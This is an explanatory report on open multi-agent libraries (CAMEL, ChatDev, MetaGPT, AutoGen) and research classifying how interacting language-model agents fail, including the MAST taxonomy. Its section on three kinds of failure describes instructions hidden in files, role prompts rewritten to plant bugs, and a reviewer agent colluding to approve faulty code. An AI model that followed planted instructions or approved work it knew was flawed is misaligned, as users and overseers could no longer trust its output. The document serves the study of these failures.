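# Open multi-agent libraries and research on how interacting language-model agents fail

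## Language-model agents, the libraries that connect them, and what counts as a failure

AutoGen, CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, which all appeared in 2023, are open-source libraries for running several language-model agents together on one task. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes in text and generates more text. The libraries use one or more such models to run agents with different roles, such as programmer and tester, and pass messages between the agents until the work is done or a limit is reached. Developers use the libraries to build applications. Researchers also use them to study why groups of agents fail at ordinary tasks, how an error or a harmful instruction passes from one agent to the next, and when agents work together against the people they serve.

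### A programmer and a reviewer

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model in a loop that plans a step, acts through any tools it has, observes the result and repeats. Research on the libraries uses the word a little more loosely, for any language model with a standing prompt, a message history and sometimes tools, such as the ability to run code. The model that generates an agent's messages is called its base model.

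The standing prompt, or role prompt, describes the agent's role and how it should behave. The project page of AG2, a descendant of AutoGen, includes a typical role prompt for a code reviewer, which ends with "Do not generate code, only suggest improvements."

Suppose a programmer agent wrote that line because a user asked for such a function. The library sent the base model the programmer's role prompt and the request, and got the code back. It now adds the code to the reviewer's message history and sends the base model that history and the reviewer's role prompt. The model returns a comment that the function is useless for large numbers because it recomputes the same values so often. The library delivers the comment to the programmer, the programmer rewrites the function, the reviewer approves, and the library stops the run. Both agents may well have the same base model. If so, they differ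 only in their role prompts, their tools and the messages each has received.

The conversation pattern is the set of rules for who speaks next, who reads each message, who checks the work and who may end the run. Here the two agents alternate, both read every message, and the reviewer checks the work and may end the run. Small changes to these rules can matter a great deal. A programmer that may end the run can do so before any review, and a function that only looks right is much less likely to pass if a test program does the checking.

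The topology is the graph of which agents pass information to which others. Two agents are connected by a single line. With a tester added, the three could form a chain, report to a central coordinator (a hub), or all read from and write to a shared message pool. A trace is the full log of one run, including every message and tool call. Traces from real tasks are long. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines of text each.

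### The four libraries

CAMEL, the first of these libraries, was developed by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, and the project dates its initial release to 21 March 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether a second agent could take over the human's part in a conversation with a chatbot, giving the next instruction and deciding when the job was done. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) paired a user agent with an assistant agent. For example, they gave the user the role of a stock trader and the assistant that of a Python programmer, and asked them to build a trading bot. They intended the library for research from the start, and their first trials produced failures in which agents swapped roles, assistants repeated instructions, and some pairs exchanged messages endlessly.

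ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) followed in July 2023, from Tsinghua University and several partners. It simulates a software company that takes a short request, such as one for a Gomoku game, through design, coding and testing. At each step, two agents talk until they agree on a result. The system was meant to produce working software with little human help.

MetaGPT, from August 2023, is also a simulated software company. The firm DeepWisdom developed it with KAUST and several other universities. Its agents fill five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) expected information to degrade in free conversation, as it does in the game of telephone, so their agents exchange documents and diagrams in prescribed formats.

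Microsoft Research, Pennsylvania State University and two other universities released AutoGen in the same month. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a general kit for defining agents, including agents through which a human takes part, and for programming "conversation patterns". The kit does not simulate a company or prescribe roles. The paper demonstrates six applications, including mathematics problems, question answering and coding. Knowing that an experiment used AutoGen therefore tells readers little about how its agents interacted, whereas ChatDev and MetaGPT each have a fairly definite way of working.

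University researchers took up the libraries quickly. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, which had appeared by May 2023, already used CAMEL's role-playing set-up, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the base model, to study how agents cooperate and where they fail. The reasons were largely practical. Because the code is open, an experimenter can change one agent's role prompt, or one rule about who speaks, and leave everything else as it was. The libraries are free, and nobody has to train a model. The main expense is the text that the base model processes, and a laboratory can keep that low by running a small open-weight model on its own hardware (Cemri and colleagues ran both ChatDev and MetaGPT with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama as well as with GPT-4o). Every message passes through the library, so researchers can get a complete trace of every run, which outsiders seldom get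 from a company's private agent team.

The libraries also came with tasks. Qian and colleagues supplied 1,200 software requests in 40 subcategories. Hong and colleagues supplied 70 and used seven of them to compare their system with others. These are requests for mini-games, data visualisations and similar small programs. Much of the research has kept to this kind of task, so its findings are mostly about agents that write small programs from scratch.

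### Where the libraries stand now

On 1 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced Agent Framework, a successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, the company's other library for building agents. Microsoft told VentureBeat that the two older libraries would stay in maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. The front page of Microsoft's *AutoGen* now describes the library as community-managed and directs new users to Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026. It keeps the patterns that grew out of AutoGen and related work at Microsoft Research: agents in sequence or in parallel, handoffs between agents, group chat, and Magentic-One, in which a lead agent plans and directs the others.

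AG2 is a separate line of development that split from the AutoGen code in November 2024, according to AG2's documentation. Its administrators are Qingyun Wu and Chi Wang, the first and last authors of the AutoGen paper. The project has since redesigned the library, and from version 1.0 onwards, agents talk over "channels", each with its own rules. One type of channel lets two agents write whenever they like and never closes by itself. Another allows one question and one reply and then closes, and a third gives each of several agents its turn in a fixed order. The programmer and the reviewer would behave quite differently on these three channels, even with the same role prompts. The older design, with the agents and group chat of 2023, continues as AG2 Classic and will receive only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*.

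A paper that reports an experiment in "AutoGen" may therefore have used Microsoft's 2023 code, version 0.4 from January 2025, or an AG2 release. Readers need to know which version was used, along with the base model and the task.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the trace of the programmer and the reviewer ends with the reviewer approving a function that gives wrong results. This can happen in three quite different ways.

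The failure may be an accident. The reviewer may overlook the bug, or the programmer may never pass on one of the user's requirements, even though both role prompts are sound, nobody has interfered, and the two agents are cooperating as intended. Cemri and colleagues study this kind of failure. They count a run as a failure if the system does not achieve its intended task objectives, and they sorted such failures into a taxonomy of 14 types called MAST.

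Someone may also have caused the failure deliberately. An attacker, or an experimenter playing one, may have rewritten the programmer's role prompt so that it plants bugs, or hidden an instruction in a file that the programmer had to read. Fault injection is the deliberate corruption of an agent or a message to see how the rest of the system responds. Researchers measure propagation, which is how far the error or instruction travels through ordinary messages and whether the reviewer stops it. They need to compare the results with those from the same system running without interference, since some of the wrong functions would have got through anyway.

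The third possibility is collusion, in which some agents cooperate for a goal of their own at the expense of the group or the people it serves. If both agents score points for every function approved, the reviewer might approve code in which it has already found faults. Defining failure as an unfinished task is too narrow here, because the run may look successful to anyone who reads only the result. Collusion is also the hardest of the three to establish, because two agents with the same base model are likely to have the same blind spots and can agree on a wrong answer without coordinating. An experimenter has to rule that out. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent, which is also the safer usage for the experiments.

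The wrong approval looks the same in all three cases, so anyone labeling a trace has to know how the experimenter set up the run, especially each agent's prompt and incentives.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses a better-known classification. It distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, meaning that some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competitors in a market.

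Accidental failure only partly overlaps with miscoordination. In one demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5 models on different driving conventions, one to yield to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Each model followed its own convention, but the two conventions conflicted. A reviewer that overlooks a bug, by contrast, has done its own job badly. Hammond and colleagues treat failures from incompetence or vulnerability as "risk factors", outside their three failure modes, and they exclude any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system. Much of what goes wrong in ChatDev or MetaGPT would fall outside their scheme on those grounds.

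Induced failure has no separate failure mode in the scheme either. It falls under two of the risk factors, network effects (which include the propagation of errors) and multi-agent security. Conflict has little place in the ordinary use of the four libraries, where one person or organisation sets up all the agents and gives them a common task. CAMEL's role prompts even state that the two agents share a common interest. The two divisions agree most closely on collusion. Hammond and colleagues think first of competitive settings, but their definition also covers undesirable cooperation between agents whose interests are compatible, such as a reviewer that colludes with the programmer it is supposed to check.

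The division into accident, induced failure and collusion is more useful than the objectives-based one for experiments in the libraries, because it sorts failures by what the experimenter did. The objectives-based division becomes more important once agents belong to different owners.

### Agents in general, or one library's rules

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven systems and concluded that the failures reflect basic difficulties of multi-agent design and are "not just artifacts" of a particular implementation. But three of the systems, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, produced 1,357 of the traces (about 83%), and every ChatDev and MetaGPT trace came from a programming task.

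Some failures clearly result from a particular library's rules. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive agent's agreement. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, and the rate of successful tasks rose by 9.4%. *MASLab* (2025) contains a starker example from another library, AgentVerse, which begins a run by having a model list, in an exact format, the agents to recruit. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct as the base model, 57% of AgentVerse's failures on a set of mathematics problems were formatting errors that prevented the system from producing a final answer. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, though they saw similar errors in two other systems. Such failures are weak evidence about how agents interact, and a more forgiving format might prevent many of them.

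Two taxonomies from October 2026 add to the doubt. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private from one another. Several MAST types, including losing the conversation history and repeating finished steps, presuppose a shared process, and the paper finds no counterpart for them where each agent holds its own context. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cautions that its categories derive from the datasets, models and orchestration styles in its own sample.

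These experiments can still provide evidence about other systems. A reviewer could approve work it has not checked under almost any conversation pattern, and a false statement can spread wherever agents trust one another's messages. But each finding has to recur when the library, the base model or the task changes before it can be treated as evidence about interacting agents in general, rather than about the conversation pattern of the library in which the experiment ran.

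## How CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen pass messages between agents

Readers need to know how the four libraries' conversation patterns work to judge whether a finding is about agents in general or about one library's pattern. This section compares the patterns using one request: "Write a Tic-Tac-Toe game for two players. The game must reject illegal moves." An illegal move is a mark outside the board or on an occupied square. Tic-Tac-Toe is one of the 30 programming tasks that Cemri and colleagues gave to ChatDev and MetaGPT, and they chose these tasks to be fairly easy. The requirement to reject illegal moves is easy to overlook, because a program that ignores it still starts, draws a board and announces a winner. The runs described here are invented, but the mechanisms come from the libraries' original 2023 papers, and later releases may work differently.

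### CAMEL: one agent instructs and the other solves

A person gives CAMEL an idea and two roles, then takes no further part. For the game, the user agent, which gives instructions, might be a board-game designer, and the assistant agent, which provides solutions, might be a Python programmer.

Before the two begin, a third agent, the task specifier, rewrites the idea as a concrete task. Its prompt contains a word limit and an instruction to be creative and imaginative. Li and colleagues added this step because people who lack expertise in a field find it hard to write a concrete task themselves. In their trading-bot example, the task specifier added details the person had not asked for: the bot would monitor social media comments about a stock and trade on their sentiment.

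The task specifier is therefore the first agent that could lose the rule about illegal moves. It might return "a colourful two-player Tic-Tac-Toe game with a scoreboard and a choice of symbols", which is more specific than the request but omits the one thing the game must do. Both the user agent and the assistant get the specified task in their role prompts, not the person's own words, so neither could notice the omission. If the task specifier keeps the rule, it is in both agents' prompts at every turn.

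The conversation then follows a simple update rule. Let M(t) be the history up to step t, which is a list of pairs, each made up of an instruction I and the solution S that answered it. U is the user agent and A the assistant:

```
I(t+1) = U( M(t) )
S(t+1) = A( M(t), I(t+1) )
M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ { ( I(t+1), S(t+1) ) }
```

The user agent reads the history and writes the next instruction. The assistant reads the same history and the new instruction, then writes a solution. The library adds both messages to the history, and the cycle repeats. In the example, the user agent might first ask for a board, then for a function that places a mark, then for one that detects a winner. When the assistant writes the third solution, it has the first two in its history. No message can go missing between the two agents. However, the model has to process the whole history again at each turn, so the total amount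 of text it processes grows with the square of the conversation's length.

Li and colleagues call their method inception prompting. People write prompts only at the start, one for the task specifier and one for each of the two roles, and from then on the agents prompt each other. Because no one corrects a conversation that goes off course, people have to anticipate problems when they write the role prompts. Li and colleagues observed four kinds of problems with GPT-3.5-turbo as the base model.

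In role flipping, the assistant started giving instructions and the user agent followed them. To prevent this, both role prompts include the line "Never flip roles!", and the assistant's prompt adds "Never instruct me!" Questions from the assistant could also cause a flip, so Li and colleagues advise against letting it ask any.

In other conversations the assistant repeated the instruction it had received, or sent what the CAMEL paper calls a flake reply, a promise to do the task, typically beginning "I will", without any of the work. The assistant's prompt requires every answer to begin with the word "Solution", to be specific, and to include implementations and examples.

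The fourth kind was the endless loop, in which the agents kept thanking each other or saying goodbye, in some cases even after their messages acknowledged the loop. The prompts now require the assistant to end each solution with "Next request." and the user agent to reply with only a fixed end-of-task marker once the task is done.

The language model may not follow these instructions, so Li and colleagues also built stopping conditions into the run. A conversation ends when the user agent sends the marker, when it has given no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant gives an instruction, when either agent reaches the base model's limit on text length, or when the two have exchanged 40 messages. These conditions stop a conversation in which the agents have switched roles, but they don't correct the roles.

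CAMEL checks its work poorly in the Tic-Tac-Toe example because the user agent only reads each solution before deciding whether to accept it, and no step runs the code. The user agent could send the end-of-task marker while the function that places a mark still overwrites occupied squares. Li and colleagues describe an optional critic, either an agent or a person, that can choose between proposals or comment on them, but the critic also works by reading. Wu and colleagues tried CAMEL on mathematics problems and attributed its poor results mainly to the lack of tools for running code. They were promoting a rival library and called the trial preliminary, but CAMEL's design does lack those tools.

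Li and colleagues' evaluation would not have exposed the missing rule either. On 100 coding tasks, GPT-4 condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution, compared it with a single answer from GPT-3.5-turbo, and preferred CAMEL's in 76% of cases. Li and colleagues used human judges only for the tasks without code, arguing that people find code hard to assess without running it.

### ChatDev: a chain of two-agent dialogues

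ChatDev links several CAMEL-style conversations in sequence. Qian and colleagues adopted inception prompting to deal with the same problems, including flipped roles and repeated instructions, but gave each conversation only a small part of the job. The work is divided into five subtasks in three phases. Design is a single subtask. Coding involves writing the program and then completing its unfinished parts. Testing involves a code review, in which a reviewer agent reads the program, and a system test, in which the program runs. *Think-on-Process* (2024) describes a version of ChatDev with a fourth phase, documentation, which follows testing and does not affect who checks the program.

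In each ChatDev subtask, one agent instructs and the other assists, and the solution they agree on may be text or code. Both agents have the dialogue so far within a phase, but ChatDev passes only the solutions to later phases. The first message of a new phase combines a fixed prompt for that phase with the solutions from all earlier phases. Qian and colleagues designed it this way because base models can process only limited text, and because they wanted each pair to concentrate on its own subtask.

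Suppose the two design agents spend six messages working out what counts as an illegal move, then agree on "a two-player Tic-Tac-Toe game in Python with a graphical board". The six messages don't carry over to the coding phase, so whether the programmer learns the rule depends on the prompt that opens that phase. The programmer may still recover the rule if the prompt repeats the original request. If it gives only the design, the rule is lost, and the reviewer and tester can't notice the omission because they never read the rule either.

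ChatDev also has a technique for dealing with vague instructions, which Qian and colleagues call communicative dehallucination. Normally, the assistant answers the instructor's instruction directly. Here, it first asks the instructor for details, such as the exact name of a software package the program needs, and may ask several times before answering. For example, a programmer told to "handle invalid input" could ask whether that includes a move to an occupied square.

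ChatDev activates this device only during code completion, review and testing, not during design or the first writing of the program, when the rule in the example is most likely to disappear. The assistant's question also goes to the instructor, which is another agent, rather than to the person who made the request. The instructor usually has the same base model and summaries as the assistant, and it may give a confident but wrong answer.

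Qian and colleagues tested the device by removing it, using ChatGPT-3.5. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 84%, and the share without placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%. When they instead removed the role descriptions from the agents' prompts, only 58% of programs ran. These figures measure whether a program is complete and starts. A third measure, consistency, is meant to capture how well the program fits the request. It compares numerical representations of the request and the code, and it stayed between 0.74 and 0.80 in every variant. A Tic-Tac-Toe program without the rule would therefore probably score about as well as one with it.

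The checks inside ChatDev have a similar bias. Unimplemented methods were the most common topic in the reviews, at about 35% of discussions. In the system tests, where agents see the program's output, the most common error was a missing module, at about 46%. A tic-tac-toe game that lets O overwrite X has all its methods and modules and does not crash. The reviewer could catch the fault by reading the code with the rule in mind, but it is not required to. Cemri and colleagues describe a ChatDev chess program that passed the review phases although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess.

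In ChatDev, a subtask ends when the assistant opens its reply with a marker for an agreed solution, when two rounds of changes leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. According to Cemri and colleagues' summary, either agent can send the marker, which would explain how the chief product officer agent could close a conversation without the chief executive agent's agreement. If an agent stops too soon, only its own dialogue ends, and the chain continues from whatever solution that dialogue produced.

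### MetaGPT: documents in a shared pool

In MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues, agents exchange documents instead of dialogue. The system follows what they call standardized operating procedures, which fix the order of the roles and what each must hand over. In the paper's example, the product manager agent turns the request into a requirements document with goals, user stories, a look at competing products and a list of requirements. From that, the architect produces a list of files, data structures, interface definitions and a diagram of how the parts of the program call one another. The project manager divides the design into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance engineer writes tests for it.

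The prescribed headings include an obvious place for the rule about illegal moves. In the samples that Hong and colleagues print, the requirements document opens with a section restating the request, and the architect's document ends with a section for anything unclear, where the agent has written that the requirement is clear. Hong and colleagues write that the documents contain all the necessary information, but a format can only ensure that there is some text under each heading, so their claim is better read as the aim of the design.

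The rule is most likely to go missing in the architect's document. The interface might list one function that places a mark and another that detects a winner, but none that checks a move. Because the engineer's job is to write the classes and functions the design outlines, it may write both functions correctly and never write the check.

The shared message pool gives agents a way to recover omitted information. Agents publish their documents there instead of sending them to one recipient, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The architect, for example, mainly follows the product manager's document and has less use for the quality-assurance engineer's documents. An agent starts work only when it has received everything it depends on. Subscriptions mean that agents don't have to read everything, but they can also fetch other documents directly from the pool. The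 engineer could therefore go back to the requirements document and find the rule that the architect left out.

After writing code, MetaGPT's engineer agent writes and runs unit tests, which are small programs that each check one part of the code. If there is an error, the agent compares the code with the requirements and the design, corrects it and tries again, up to three times. Hong and colleagues added this step because agents in their first versions had overlooked errors when they reviewed code by reading it. Testing raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and by 5.4 points on the 427 problems of MBPP. On seven larger software tasks, the average number of corrections that people had to make by hand fell from 2.25 to 0.83, while the score for how well the programs ran rose only from 3.67 to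 3.75 out of 4.

But the same agent writes the code and the tests. If the engineer has overlooked the rule against playing on an occupied square, its tests probably won't check for it either. The tests will then pass, and the engineer will never compare the code with the requirements document. The quality-assurance engineer comes next, but it starts from the engineer's code. The paper's sample tests, for a component that picks colours, check that the default colour is black and that a stored colour can be read back. Similar tests for Tic-Tac-Toe would check that a new board is empty and that a mark appears where a player puts it, and both would pass even if the rule were missing.

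MetaGPT's roles work in a fixed order, and the run ends once the last role has done its work, without any agent deciding that it is over. The order includes no step at which the quality-assurance engineer can send the requirements document back to the product manager for correction.

The two papers do not establish whether documents or dialogues produce better software, because they use different tasks and measures, and each team's comparison favours its own library. Hong and colleagues had people score programs for seven tasks from 1 to 4, and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 against ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues used their own set of requests with ChatGPT-3.5, and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's.

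### AutoGen: automatic replies and a group-chat manager

AutoGen supplies components that developers use to build their own conversation patterns. When an agent receives a message, it automatically generates a reply and sends it back to the sender, unless a stopping condition applies. The reply can come from a language model, a person or running code. Each reply triggers the next, so no separate controller is necessary. Each agent keeps its own history of messages sent and received.

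Wu and colleagues recommend starting with two ready-made agents: an assistant, which uses a language model, and a user proxy, which stands in for the person and can run code. In the example, the user proxy passes on the request word for word, the assistant writes the game, and the user proxy runs it and returns the output. The assistant then corrects the program or declares the work finished. Because no agent summarises the request, the rule stays in the assistant's history for as long as the history fits in the model's context window.

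Running the program does not test the rule unless the assistant also writes a script that plays some moves, including an illegal one. A Tic-Tac-Toe game that starts and waits for a player's move gives the user proxy very little to report. The assistant is prompted by default to reply "TERMINATE" when everything is done, so the agent that wrote the program also decides whether it is good enough. A developer can change this in a few lines of code, for instance by capping the number of automatic replies or by having the user proxy consult a person at every turn, who could then try to play on an occupied square.

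With more than two agents, a developer can use a group chat. A manager agent repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects its message and broadcasts it to all the others. A language model chooses the speaker based on the roles and the conversation so far. Wu and colleagues tried a group of four: a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and an agent that runs code. Every member has the request and every later message, so the rule is unlikely to be lost. The critic's check is more likely to be missed, because the manager might go from the engineer straight to the agent that runs the code and never call on the critic.

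AutoGen's pilot study suggests that the method of choosing the next speaker matters. On 12 hand-written tasks with GPT-4, the group chat succeeded 11 times when the manager's prompt framed the choice as role-play, and 8 times when the prompt simply listed the roles, the history and the next task. The pair of ready-made agents succeeded 9 times. Twelve tasks are too few to rank the three designs. They differed more in whether they stopped properly. The pair failed to terminate properly on 3 of the 12 tasks with GPT-4 and on 9 with GPT-3.5-turbo, while neither group chat had any such failures.

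Other applications in the paper restrict which agents read which messages. In one, which answers questions about supply chains, a "commander" agent receives code from a "writer" and has a "safeguard" agent screen it before running it. The writer and safeguard communicate only through the commander. The safeguard looks for malicious code and information leaks, so it would have no reason to flag a harmless program with a bug, such as a Tic-Tac-Toe game that overwrites marks.

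The paper's chess application comes closest to the example. Two agents play, and a third, the board agent, tracks the position. It uses a language model to turn a player's message into standard notation, then checks the move with a program that applies the rules of chess. If the move is illegal, the player gets an error message and must propose another. When Wu and colleagues removed the board agent and told the players in their prompts to make sure all moves were legal, illegal moves disrupted the game. They present this as a demonstration and do not count the illegal moves, but it illustrates the difference between asking a model to follow a rule and having a program enforce it.

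A developer could check the Tic-Tac-Toe program in the same way, by adding an agent that runs one fixed test on every draft. The agent puts X in the centre, then tries to put O there, and returns the draft to its author if the game accepts the second move. The program would have to pass this test even if the other agents agreed it was finished. AutoGen allows this check, but the developer has to come up with it.

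### The four designs compared

The table sets out the designs as the original papers describe them. For AutoGen it covers the ready-made pair and the group chat.

| | CAMEL | ChatDev | MetaGPT | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next speaker | User agent and assistant alternate | Two agents alternate within each subtask; the order of subtasks is fixed | Roles act in a fixed order, each once its documents have arrived | Pair: the recipient replies to the sender. Group: the manager picks |
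| Visibility of messages | Both agents have the specified task and the full history | Both agents have the current phase's dialogue, but only the solutions from earlier phases | Documents go into a shared pool; each role subscribes to some and can fetch others | Pair and group: every member has every message |
| Checking | The user agent reads the solutions; nothing runs the code | A reviewer reads the code; a tester works from the output of running it | The engineer runs its own tests; the quality-assurance engineer writes more | Pair: the user proxy runs the code. Group: whatever checkers the developer adds |
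| Stopping | User agent's marker, a flipped role, three rounds without an instruction, the text limit or 40 messages | Per subtask: a marker for agreement, two rounds without a change to the code, or ten rounds | The end of the sequence; three retries for the code | The word "TERMINATE", or limits that the developer sets |
| Form of messages | Free text under fixed labels | Free conversation, from which the library extracts text or code | Documents, diagrams and code in prescribed formats | Free text and code, unless the developer prescribes more |

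The table suggests which failures each pattern makes easy and which it rules out. The points below are inferred from the designs rather than from measurements, and a library's code may differ from its paper.

A requirement can disappear only where an agent rewrites it and later agents depend on the new version. CAMEL has one such point, the task specifier. ChatDev has one at each boundary between phases, and MetaGPT has one at each document, although agents can still read earlier documents in the message pool. AutoGen's pair and group chats have none, as long as the whole history fits in the base model's context window. An agent may also ignore a requirement it received. The two failures can look alike in a trace, so anyone labeling the trace has to check what the agent received before deciding that information was lost.

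A run can most easily stop too early when one agent's message can end it, as the user agent's can in CAMEL and the assistant's can in AutoGen's ready-made pair. A ChatDev agent can cut short only one subtask. In MetaGPT as Hong and colleagues describe it, no agent can end the run early, so an experiment that reports premature termination by an agent's decision probably used a changed version of the library or a broader definition of the failure. Endless conversation is impossible in CAMEL and ChatDev because they limit messages and rounds, and in MetaGPT because its only loop allows three retries, but a run can still reach its limit without making progress. In AutoGen, a conversation can be endless if the developer has not set a limit.

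Role flipping, as CAMEL uses the term, can happen only when one agent is supposed to instruct another in conversation. ChatDev inherits this risk from CAMEL, and it also reverses the roles on purpose for a few messages so that an agent can ask questions, which could make an accidental flip harder to recognise. MetaGPT's agents hand over documents instead of instructing one another in dialogue, so they cannot flip roles in this sense. An agent could still do another's job badly in its own document, for example if the architect invented new requirements. In AutoGen's group chat, the manager might never choose an agent whose contribution the group needs to speak, a failure that cannot occur in the other three systems.

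None of the four handles an unclear request well without a person present. CAMEL discourages questions because they can cause the agents to swap roles. ChatDev allows questions, but another agent answers them. MetaGPT's documents have a place for open points, but its fixed sequence has no step for resolving them. AutoGen can ask a person through the user proxy if the developer has enabled that option. In fully automatic runs, which are usual in experiments, an agent that is unsure about a requirement, such as what counts as an illegal move, has to guess or ask another agent.

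The patterns also differ in how far a mistake can spread. A false statement in AutoGen's group chat reaches every member at once, including any critic that might correct it. A mistake in ChatDev's agreed design reaches all the later phases without the discussion that might have shown it to be doubtful. A mistake in MetaGPT's requirements document affects every role that builds on it, and the product manager has no later turn to correct it.

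Such differences depend on which agents receive which messages, so an experiment that changes how messages travel no longer quite tests the original library. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, class MetaGPT as a linear system, in which each agent reports only to the next, and CAMEL as a flat one, in which agents communicate both ways. They write that all the systems they studied used direct messages, without broadcasting. Going by that description, their MetaGPT seems closer to a plain chain than to the shared pool of the original paper. In a plain chain, an engineer that receives a design without the rule about illegal moves can't go back to the requirements document to find it.

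## How failures in these systems were classified: the MAST taxonomy

The rules of the four libraries suggest where a run is likely to go wrong, but someone has to read traces to find out what does go wrong. Two readers may describe the same fault differently. For example, a Tic-Tac-Toe game that accepts illegal moves could count as a lost requirement, a careless review or a run that stopped too soon. Cemri and colleagues built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, so that readers would give the same fault the same name.

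### From 150 traces to a list of failure modes

Six annotators with experience of agent systems each spent more than 20 hours reading and annotating traces. They covered about 150 traces, more than 30 from each of five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs, and AG2 solved school-level mathematics problems from the GSM-Plus set. HyperAgent, in which a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code, repaired bugs from real software projects. In AppWorld, a supervisor agent directed others that each operated a simulated app, such as Gmail or Spotify. The systems used GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, and the tasks were of the kind each system was meant to handle, not deliberately hard ones.

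The MAST researchers used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which categories come from the material instead of being chosen in advance. Annotators marked passages where something went wrong, gave them short labels and compared these with the labels already in use. They kept reading until further traces produced no new labels, and the group then sorted related labels into failure modes.

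The annotators deliberately left out faults that only waste time or money. In one AppWorld trace, two agents took ten rounds to fetch ten songs one at a time, although a single request would have fetched them all. MAST has no entry for inefficiency as such, for security, or for some of the faults that developers report on GitHub.

A list of this kind is of little use if people apply it differently, so three annotators tested it in rounds. In each round they independently labelled the same five traces, deciding for every failure mode whether it was present. Simple percentage agreement would have flattered them. Most modes are absent from most traces, so two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and p_e as the share on which they would agree by chance given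 how often each answers "yes", it is

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each label five traces for 14 modes, for 70 decisions in total. Each answers "yes" 10 times, and they both answer "yes" on 5 of the same decisions. They disagree on 10 decisions and agree on 60, so p_o is 60/70, or 0.857. If they had placed their 10 "yes" answers at random, they would agree on average on (10/70)² + (60/70)² of the decisions, or 0.755. Kappa is then (0.857 − 0.755) / (1 − 0.755), or about 0.42, even though the annotators agree on 86% of the decisions. If they had shared 8 of their 10 "yes" answers, kappa would have been 0.77.

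In the first round, the three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.24. They rewrote definitions, split some failure modes, merged or dropped others, and then annotated five new traces, one from each system. Kappa was 0.92 on those traces and 0.84 on another five. The 0.88 in the paper's abstract is the mean of these last two rounds.

A kappa above 0.8 is usually read as strong agreement, but these scores come from only ten traces, labelled by people who had just spent hours settling the definitions together. Newcomers working only from the written list might agree less. The team's released human labels list 18 modes in the first round, 17 in the next two and 14 only in a fourth, which appears to be a later test on two systems the annotators had not seen (kappa 0.79). The scores of 0.92 and 0.84 therefore seem to come from a slightly longer list than the published one.

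### The 14 modes and their shares

The table lists the failure modes with shortened definitions. The shares are percentages of all failure labels in the dataset, not of runs, and one run can have several labels. The April 2025 version of the paper covered about 200 traces, and the October version covered 1,642.

| | Failure mode | Definition | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System design issues ("specification issues" in April) | | 41.8% | 44.2% |
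| 1.1 | Disobey task specification | The work violates a stated requirement or constraint of the task | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| 1.2 | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role and behaves like another | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.3 | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo a step they have already finished | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| 1.4 | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the agent goes back to an earlier state | 3.3% | 2.8% |
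| 1.5 | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| 2 | Inter-agent misalignment | | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| 2.1 | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and loses its progress | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| 2.3 | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the objective | 7.2% | 7.4% |
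| 2.4 | Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and does not pass it on | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 2.5 | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| 3 | Task verification | | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| 3.1 | Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective | 7.8% | 6.2% |
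| 3.2 | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the check on the result | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| 3.3 | Incorrect verification | Agents check the result but the check is wrong or inadequate | 6.7% | 9.1% |

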